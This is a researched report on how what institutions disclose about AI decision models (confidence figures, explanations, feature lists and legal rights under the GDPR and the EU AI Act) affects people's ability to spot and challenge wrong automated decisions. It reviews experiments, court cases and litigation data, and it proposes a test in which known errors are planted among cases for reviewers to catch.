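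Training can reduce overconfidence without making people's ratings better at telling cases apart. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Some practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time but gave cautious probabilities. When they later worked without the AI, their judgements were less extreme and better calibrated. But they didn't clearly improve more at distinguishing cancerous from non-cancerous cells than people who had seen the same AI give confident probabilities or plain answers. An office that ranks appeals by reviewers' confidence would therefore gain little from such training.

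An institution could instead rank challenges by how likely the model is to be wrong. *Knowing What You Know* describes a second model that estimated how likely a bookkeeper was to confirm a prediction, based on the first model's confidence and the history of each supplier, category and client. Bookkeepers had corrected 92.5% of the 20% of transactions with the lowest estimates. This method missed 29.1% of all corrections, compared with 36.3% for the first model's own confidence. But because the second model learns from past corrections, it will repeat reviewers' oversights. It would also rank an applicant's challenge low if the only sign of an error were something the applicant knows but the records don't contain.

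Stated confidence would also become less informative once people knew that it mattered. Participants in these experiments had nothing to gain by exaggerating, but an applicant who learns that confident appeals get more attention has a reason to claim certainty. An office that reads every challenge can safely use confidence to decide which to read first, because a poor ranking would only delay some of them.

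### Disagreement and confirmation

These experiments suggest that partial information can make people's confidence match their accuracy more closely when it reveals a disagreement with the model. In the loan experiment, confidence fell most on the cases that people tended to get wrong. The experiments also suggest that partial information can inflate confidence when it confirms what people expected, since the job-centre counsellors were more confident when the explanation named causes they already believed in.

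This inference draws on very different tasks. The finance professionals decided whether to hand over a prediction, while the counsellors assessed real people and could see the model's answer as they did so. The evidence also conflicts in places, as the finance professionals who thought the AI reasoned as they did gained almost no confidence. A list of reasons for one decision may reassure people more than charts of a model's general logic, but no experiment has compared the two while also varying whether the explanation agrees with the reviewer.

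Disagreement with the model is useful only when reviewers have reason to doubt their own method. Among the medical students who saw GPT-4o's reasoning, those who were accurate but unsure were harmed most when the AI was wrong. They needed more confidence in their own answers, and a persuasive argument against those answers reduced it. The estate agents were badly overconfident, and the AI priced apartments far better than they did, so doubting themselves helped them. A refused applicant who knows that a debt on the file isn't theirs has no such reason for doubt, however much the model's logic differs from their own.

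## What are people told when they challenge real decisions, and how do they fare?

Researchers choose what reviewers learn about a model in an experiment, but the law sets the minimum that a bank, employer or public body must tell someone it turns down. The law mostly requires an account of the decision and seldom gives the person a way to test that account. Records of who challenges a decision and wins are incomplete, and they cover only people who objected.

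### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, tried to find out why. Her dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what people in the EU may learn about an automated decision.

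The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. Article 22(3) requires organisations to let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22(3) covers decisions that an organisation needs to make for a contract or makes with the person's explicit consent. If another law authorises the automated decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

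Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The company gave no further information, but the Vienna authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done its duty.

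CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

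The Court of Justice of the European Union required organisations to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles they actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data was used. According to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must also be able to understand how that data was used. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the favourable result it had sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

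On this reading, the words "actually applied" mean that even a concise and intelligible rationale from a language model would not meet the requirement unless it described how the system had reached the result.

The ruling therefore gives people feature disclosure and some explanation of their own result. The suggested statement about how different data would have changed the result resembles a counterfactual explanation. It has similar gaps, because the Court did not say that people may choose which changes to ask about. People can check the data themselves, since another part of Article 15 gives them access to their records. But someone who finds a mistake cannot show that it affected the result unless the organisation has disclosed the effect of changing that entry.

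Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal trade secrets. The Court rejected that general rule. An organisation that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. A judge may learn more about the model than the person contesting its decision. This makes false claims of secrecy harder to sustain, but the judge may not spot a mistaken entry because they don't know the facts of the person's life.

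The dispute was over a contract worth €120 a year. More than five years after the 2019 ruling in CK's favour, the Court left it to the court in Vienna to decide what she should receive.

### The main elements, or the main reasons

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that these GDPR provisions miss. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, so it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. It covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. People who believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

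An applicant could therefore learn that a loan officer saw a score before refusing the loan, and which considerations mattered most. This is a local explanation plus some information about the procedure. Article 86 doesn't mention weights, thresholds or a copy of the data, and it doesn't create a right of appeal. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is a demanding interpretation because the article doesn't mention challenges.

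The start date is not entirely clear. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the general start date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also describes the change as postponing only particular obligations and categories of system.

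However, the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027, and the amended timetable doesn't settle whether people can use the Article 86 right before then. A bank could argue that they can't, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other chapters but not the one containing Article 86.

US lenders have a narrower duty to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. The resulting list is a very brief local explanation. Stewart points out that someone told about a "high debt-to-income ratio" can't confirm that the lender calculated it correctly, compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, or test whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the result. US law also lets people dispute entries in their credit reports, but correcting an entry doesn't by itself reverse the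 refusal.

### What affected people ask for

People who imagine challenging a decision want the reason and the proof before an explanation of how the model works. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had let out their homes for short stays, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. The interviews used a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday lets to investigate. The city had planned a pilot for 2020 but hadn't put the system into use by January 2024.

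Participants read a letter that appeared to come from their own city. According to the letter, the housing department had found that they were letting their home illegally. This was a first warning, with a possible penalty of up to €21,750, and they had six weeks to object by phone. The researchers then showed them a sheet that described the system's purpose, data and type of model and listed what had raised their home's risk score, beginning with the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

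All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features didn't satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. The list showed why the model suspected the address, but it included features an owner can't rebut, such as a street code. To answer an accusation of illegal letting, an owner needs to know which rule they supposedly broke and what evidence the city has, such as an advertisement or the dates of a stay.

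Participants' interest in the model depended on the situation they imagined. If they had broken the rules, they would accept the warning once they saw the evidence. Some questioned the system itself, but only when they imagined never having let the home, because it is hard to prove that something didn't happen. Those who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for details of how it worked. Those who knew more wanted information about the data so that they could raise concerns about bias or privacy. Generally, only people with experience of AI fairness wanted to challenge the feature weights or how the city had developed the model.

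Participants also generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought people could challenge the system itself more effectively as a group, partly because comparing cases can reveal repeated errors that one person can't detect from a single refusal, however detailed the explanation.

The participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, were stating preferences about a hypothetical accusation. Yurrita and colleagues didn't test whether any of the information helped people challenge the right decisions. A few participants said they wouldn't have read the sheet outside an interview, but some raised concerns about the system only after reading it, so people may undervalue information until they see it.

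In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 participants each ask their own questions about one of two systems. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. One system was an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A company built it for Austria's employment agency, which never put it into use. The other was a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people. Participants had 30 minutes to question a researcher, who answered aloud, and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

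Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but only four felt that they understood the system better, while six felt that they understood it less. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," one job-seeker said. This may have been progress if they had previously overestimated their understanding, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. The increase in confidence is harder to interpret, because people who became more confident didn't necessarily feel that they understood more. Schmude and colleagues didn't test what participants had learned. Every participant also received answers, so some of the change may have come from thinking for half an hour rather than from the answers.

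Participants in this study often asked which inputs the employment algorithm used, mostly before the researchers gave them a list of suggested questions. The homeowners had found similar information unhelpful, probably because their task was different. People deciding whether an agency should use an algorithm need to know which inputs it uses, whereas someone accused on the basis of its output needs to know what they supposedly did. The two groups also faced different risks, so the rise in confidence about a vote may not carry over to an appeal.

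### Where a challenge can fail

Even a perfect explanation can leave someone unable to challenge a decision. Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- **Opacity:** the person doesn't know why the decision went against them.
- **Explanation without evidence:** the person knows the stated reason but can't check it.
- **Evidence without a forum:** the person has evidence of an error, but nobody has to hear the case.
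- **A forum without standards:** the person can appeal, but the reviewers have no clear criteria for deciding.
- **Standards without remedies:** the person wins and nothing changes.

CK met several of these problems. She learned little from the remark about equal weighting and had no way to check it. She did have a forum for her challenge and won there in 2019, but she received no further information because the authority declined to enforce the ruling. Clearer disclosure could have solved her earlier problems, but not the lack of enforcement.

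Stewart also examined how challenges fare in practice, using 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm had played a material role. They covered employment, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare, benefits, criminal justice and online platforms. A case counted as successful if it ended in a judgment or order for the claimant, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 168 cases, 120 had ended:

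| Claimant's access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Among claimants with access to evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the organisation had given detailed reasons, vague ones or none. Four claimants received detailed reasons but no access, and all four lost. (The paper's tables disagree slightly about how many cases failed in each group.)

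Two of Stewart's examples suggest why access might matter. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law compared results across applicants, showed that hiring software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, filtered out older people, and obtained $365,000 from the company. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not verify the risk score a judge had considered when sentencing him or compare it with the scores of similar defendants. The state's Supreme Court upheld the use of the score.

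But the way Stewart collected and classified the cases accounts for part of the pattern. Stewart deliberately included regulators' formal findings and larger settlements, which count as successes by definition. One researcher did all the classification. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Someone who can make a specific claim probably has a stronger case anyway. Government agencies and well-funded organisations had access in all 85 of their resolved cases, so the effects of evidence and resources are also hard to separate.

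Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and doesn't claim that access causes success. Stewart argues that a fair procedure should let people obtain evidence before anyone judges whether their complaint is good. This is reasonable, but the success rates don't show how many wrong decisions greater access would correct.

Evidence can't help when the law doesn't recognise the complaint. All six challenges that failed with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, although the Supreme Court decided one of the cases, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds. In the only challenge that succeeded without access, California reversed mass lockouts from a state benefits system in 2021 after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

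### Who appeals, and with what

Most people who object to a decision appeal internally and never reach a court. A high success rate on those appeals may not mean that people are good at recognising wrong decisions, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a health insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment, 100 patients appeal, and the insurer reverses 80 of those refusals. The 100 patients appealed because their doctors offered to send in missing test results, and everyone who got this offer accepted it. None of them judged whether the refusal was right. The insurer reversed the refusals because it had new evidence, and its original decisions may have been reasonable given the files it had.

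The 80% success rate also leaves out the 900 patients who didn't appeal, so it stays the same however many of them were wrongly refused. If none were, the appeals caught every error. If 180 were, the appeals caught 80 errors out of 260, or about 31%.

Changing what is disclosed would change who appeals, which makes the success rate even harder to interpret. Suppose the insurer starts sending clearer notices, and 200 patients appeal instead of 100. If the insurer reverses 120 refusals, the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, but 40 more patients get their treatment. Unsuccessful appeals also rise from 20 to 80, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how burdensome those appeals are. A persuasive notice might instead discourage everyone except 30 patients whose refusals contained obvious errors. If 29 of them won, the success rate would rise to 97%, but the insurer would reverse 51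 fewer refusals than it did with the original notices.

A success rate also doesn't show whether software caused the errors. US insurers that run private Medicare plans and large online platforms in the EU have to report the outcomes of appeals, but their totals combine automated and human decisions. An algorithm might have made the decision, recommended it to an employee, or only chosen the case for review. These situations require different kinds of disclosure, and a combined rate doesn't distinguish between them.

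To measure the effect of disclosure itself, an institution would need to send different notices to randomly chosen groups of people it had turned down. It would record the model's role in each decision, who appealed, how confident they were, what grounds they gave and whether they supplied new evidence.

Independent reviewers would then need to re-examine a random sample of all the refusals, including those that nobody appealed, without knowing which notice each person had received. They could judge each case first on the original file and then with any new facts from the person. This would separate refusals that were wrong on the original file from those that only new evidence showed to be wrong. If reviewers checked a random 200 of the insurer's 900 unappealed refusals and found 40 wrong, they could estimate that about 180 of the 900 were wrong. The insurer could then compare the notices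 by how many wrong refusals each helped patients catch and how many correct ones it led them to challenge.

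## How should partial disclosure be designed?

Before comparing notices, an institution has to decide what they contain, when people see them, whether people can skip them and who picks the facts. Researchers have tested versions of each choice, mostly with people using a model's advice, but appeals may work differently.

### The model's weak spots

An overall accuracy figure doesn't help a reviewer decide which cases to doubt. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a figure that varies by case. They asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, in most cases with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers also trained a second model to find where the first tended to go wrong. One group saw how often the first model had been right about similar people.

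| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%, and even the best group got only one more case in 40 right. The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, but the researchers had recruited the people without AI separately instead of assigning them at random. People who saw the accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance.

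The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the model's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both below 80% for four of these errors and both above 80% for the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure followed the AI less often on the first four errors and more often on the other four. A bank that wants to show such a figure should therefore find out for how many of its model's errors the figure is low. If it is high for most of them, reviewers will catch fewer errors than they would without it.

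Behzad and colleagues conclude that their display helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than the model's confidence did, but the difference was not significant. Participants also never learned what the weaknesses were. The second model, a decision tree, could have shown, for example, that the first model often misjudged part-time workers, but the researchers left the tree out because they thought it would overwhelm people. A reviewer who sees a figure of 60% learns to be careful but not what to check, so a plain description of the weakness might work better.

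Whether people check an AI's answer depends partly on how much effort it takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, ran five studies with 731 people and found that overreliance varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. They suggest that some explanations have failed to help because they didn't make the AI's answer much easier to verify.

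An incomplete explanation can also make people do some of the work themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. But people could check these suggestions themselves by adding up distances or rereading a sentence. An applicant refused by a bank can't work out the missing part of an explanation this way, because it depends on the bank's model.

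### What the model lacks, and what it has on file

Telling reviewers what the model didn't consider may matter as much as listing what it did. Reviewers who get only the list have to compare it with everything they know about the case to find a gap. People are bad at noticing missing information, as the readers who saw one side of the school merger showed. A sentence such as "the model has no information about your current job" identifies the gap for them.

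There is little evidence on whether telling people what a model leaves out helps them. Teaching people which inputs an algorithm used improved their demand forecasts, but the researchers didn't separately test telling them what was missing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, telling people that a model ignored marital status made no measurable difference, but marital status added little information in that task. Disclosing omissions could also lead applicants to challenge correct decisions if they assume that a missing fact would have changed the result. Every model omits many facts, so someone has to choose the few that matter enough to disclose.

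Including the data held on the person in the notice is easier to justify, because a wrong entry can be enough to overturn a decision. People in the EU can already request their data, but many won't think to. Printing the entries that the model used would let them see those entries without asking. This would help a loan officer less, because the officer usually can't tell whether a debt is real. Experiments rarely test this kind of disclosure, since most participants judge strangers' records and have no way of knowing that an entry is false.

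### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Many designers propose having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses techniques that make people think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, though people disliked it.

A more recent trial found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it fail in stages. Its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings,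 then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign of a malfunction.

Physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so these percentages are also the shares of the AI's errors that physicians caught.

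The 13-point gap in the last block is uncertain. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = .037), but with 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, chance would produce a last-block gap this large about 9 times in 100. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

Among the physicians who judged first, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing it. Their confidence in those first answers had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI didn't drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. Only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5%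 reported noticing it when asked directly.

The 96% figure described how the AI had performed in testing, and it was badly out of date by the end of the trial. Every physician saw the figure, so the trial can't show how they would have done without it. If it did mislead them, institutions should date their accuracy figures and withdraw them when performance changes.

Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, and the failure was more sudden than most real ones. The trial also varied when participants saw the AI's answer, but gave them all the same information about how it worked. An office could still do better by explaining a model's general logic before reviewers see any cases, as in the experiment that made estate agents less overconfident.

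Judging first worked elsewhere, with the apartment prices and the sleep recordings. Heart sounds may be harder to be sure about, since these physicians rated their own ability at an average of 3 out of 5. Cognitive forcing also had mixed results in medicine before this trial. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

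### Answering the reviewer's likely objection

The information could also address the point on which the reviewer and the model are likely to disagree. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. In the contrastive explanation, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training for her, and then that the AI preferred pilates because it does more for flexibility. The usual kind of explanation listed everything in favour of pilates.

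Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the AI and five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

| | Correct with AI help | Wrong suggestions followed | Correct afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 31% | n/a | 32% |
| Usual explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

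People learned more from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a likely human choice than from the usual explanations, but the contrast didn't help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone.

The study's design made those errors unusually hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the contrastive explanation compared that exercise with another wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that participants were therefore weighing two poor options. Comparing the wrong suggestion with the right answer might have had a different effect. The comparison with people working alone is also flawed, because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20% with AI help but not those who scored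 that low alone.

Participants who chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the contrast before choosing. They also followed as many wrong suggestions as people given the usual explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a direct rebuttal is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first. A refusal letter that answers the applicant's likely objection could be similarly persuasive. It could prevent a pointless appeal when the objection is mistaken, but it could also discourage a good one. The gain in skill would be more useful to a loan officer, who will review more cases, than to someone who appeals once.

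Some designers would show information only in certain cases. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving contrastive explanations when the AI is confident, and to people who benefit from them. Khanna and colleagues estimated large gains from a similar policy, but their arithmetic doesn't support the estimate. Using the model's confidence as the trigger would also attach persuasive explanations to its most confident mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, the successful message depended on something unusual about the apartment. A bank could similarly alert reviewers to odd combinations in an application, regardless of the model's confidence.

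### Letting people skip the explanation

Reviewers can't use information they choose not to see. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to act as loan officers for a private US lender making real $10,000 loans. Recruiting News Network reports 2,512 participants. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants compared two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. About 80% chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

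According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Those paid for repayment were more likely to look at the rating and less likely to look at the explanation. The gap between the two groups in avoiding explanations was about 10 percentage points when participants knew the explanation might involve race and gender. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

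Chan interprets this avoidance as willful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. Participants who were paid when borrowers repaid could avoid this conflict between profit and fairness by not looking. The overrides were objections to discrimination and don't show that participants became better at predicting who would repay.

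A second experiment concerned accuracy, not fairness. The AI had rated a loan high-risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

That fact made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the high rating, the rating was probably too harsh, and if something else had caused it, the certificate might not matter. Yet the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers guided participants through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%. People with private information may therefore pass up the disclosure that would show them whether to use that information.

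For loan officers, this is a reason to show the explanation by default, especially when their pay depends on repayment. The drawback is that everyone then reads the explanations, including persuasive ones for wrong decisions. A bank could instead give explanations to an auditor who has no stake in the loans. Refused applicants have the opposite incentive, since evidence of discrimination would help their case, but they too may underestimate an explanation's value. A bank could add a line such as "if there was a good reason for a gap in your employment, check whether the gap counted against you".

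### Who picks the facts

Institutions usually decide what to reveal about their own models, and they can mislead people with statements that are true. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied how well people cope with a true but incomplete label. Their 330 participants answered 30 yes-or-no questions about skin photographs, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each question, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. (That is far worse than a coin toss, so real markets probably contain few systems this bad.)

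Some participants received no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy score for each. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests despite poor training data. The chances in the third column are calculated from these settings, and the last column compares people who saw the scores with people who didn't.

| Bad systems out of ten | High scorers that were good | Chance that a high scorer answers correctly | Extra correct answers per ten questions |
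|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores helped people avoid bad systems but didn't change how often they used AI. In the worst market, even someone who always picked a high scorer would usually have got a wrong answer, so the same true information about a system was good evidence in one market and poor evidence in another. The researchers didn't tell participants which market they were in, but those who saw the scores could have worked it out by counting the low scorers among the ten systems.

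Another group, in the market with nine bad systems, saw both the accuracy and the quality of the training data. They got about three more answers right per ten than people who saw neither. They could identify the system that was right 90% of the time but handed over only 57.7% of the questions, so they could have done better still. Full disclosure helped far more than the accuracy score alone in the only market where Erlei and colleagues tested both. This is evidence against their conclusion that simple disclosure rules may work better than fully detailed ones.

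Erlei and colleagues set the labels themselves, so they draw on economics, rather than their experiment, to discuss what sellers would reveal. In theory, if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best will disclose it, buyers will grow suspicious of the rest, and eventually all but the worst will disclose. In practice, sellers often reveal what flatters them and withhold the rest. When food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels, makers of healthier products tended to print them, while others often didn't. Compulsory labels revealed the bad attributes too.

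The theory works even less well for a refused applicant, who has one letter and nothing to compare it with. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how a bank that illegally used sensitive data could automatically discard any explanation that revealed this. The applicant would see only true, acceptable reasons. A regulator could limit this by fixing the contents of the letter, but fixed rules also encourage gaming. Erlei and colleagues note that public ratings led some healthcare providers to be more selective about which patients they treated.

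### Telling people more, or telling them less

Some arguments for fuller disclosure don't depend on catching errors. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) valued explanations partly as a sign of respect, and some just wanted to know why. On this view, an institution owes a refused applicant an account of the decision even if it never helps anyone win an appeal. Participants also saw explanations as a way to hold organisations responsible and to expose discrimination, for example in screening job applications.

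Outsiders such as regulators and journalists may need more information than an individual reviewer can use, because with thousands of cases they can look for discrimination that can't be seen in a single refusal. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect a failing system, because they can monitor its results across many patients. If the institution releases only what helps individual reviewers, these patterns may stay hidden.

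Supporters of selective disclosure can point to experiments in which more information made people worse at correcting a model. An institution might reasonably withhold a rationale if tests showed that it mainly persuaded people to accept wrong decisions. Extra detail also creates other risks. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* warns that someone could combine counterfactual explanations with other information to identify people in the training data. A competitor with enough explanations might also be able to reconstruct the model.

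Giving applicants and auditors different information would resolve part of this dispute. Applicants could get the entries on file and the main reasons, while auditors get the model and past decisions. But somebody must still decide what to withhold from applicants, and an institution that wants fewer appeals can describe almost any omission as a way to avoid overload. Whether selective disclosure is acceptable therefore depends on who checks those choices. It also depends on whether applicants have a right to the information regardless of its usefulness, which no experiment can settle.

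### A test with planted errors

An institution can test whether a disclosure helps its own staff catch errors. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, official guidance on AI in medicine calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether that oversight is working. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, proposes planting known errors among the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them.

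A bank could start with closed applications on which independent experts agree. It would leave most of the decisions correct and introduce different kinds of errors into the rest, because no single disclosure is likely to help with every kind.

| Planted error | Disclosure that might help |
|---|---|
| A debt in the model's data that isn't in the original documents | The entries that the model used |
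| A wrong refusal because the model lacked a fact in the officer's notes | A statement of what the model lacks |
| A wrong refusal of a kind of applicant the model often misjudges | A description of that weakness |
| A wrong refusal with a plausible rationale | Perhaps none, since a rationale may make it harder to catch |

The bank would then randomly assign loan officers to different versions of the disclosure, including one with the decision alone. Everyone should review the same mix of cases, and each version should differ from the next in only one respect. If the bank wants to know whether officers should judge first, it should vary that separately. Errors should be about as rare as they are in real work, since people who find one in every third case will look harder than usual. Using closed cases ensures that planted errors don't harm any applicants.

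For each version, the bank would record the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the share of correct decisions they challenged. It should decide beforehand how many false challenges it would accept for each extra error caught, so that nobody can adjust the standard to suit the result. It should also compare these rates between men and women and across other groups of applicants, because the highlights in the biography experiment shifted errors from one group to another.

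Officers would rate their confidence in every judgement, including the decisions they let stand, before they learn whether they were right. The bank could then see whether a disclosure made officers more confident in their correct challenges specifically or in all their judgements. It could also see whether officers had doubts about the errors they missed. If they did, reviewing the decisions they were least sure about upholding would catch some of those errors.

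Such a test needs many cases. If officers catch 50% of planted errors with the decision alone, the bank needs about 390 judgements of planted errors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the 5% significance level. If one case in ten contains an error, the bank needs about 3,900 reviews per version, and more in practice because one officer's judgements tend to resemble each other. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, each group made 240 judgements of errors, all from 24 people.
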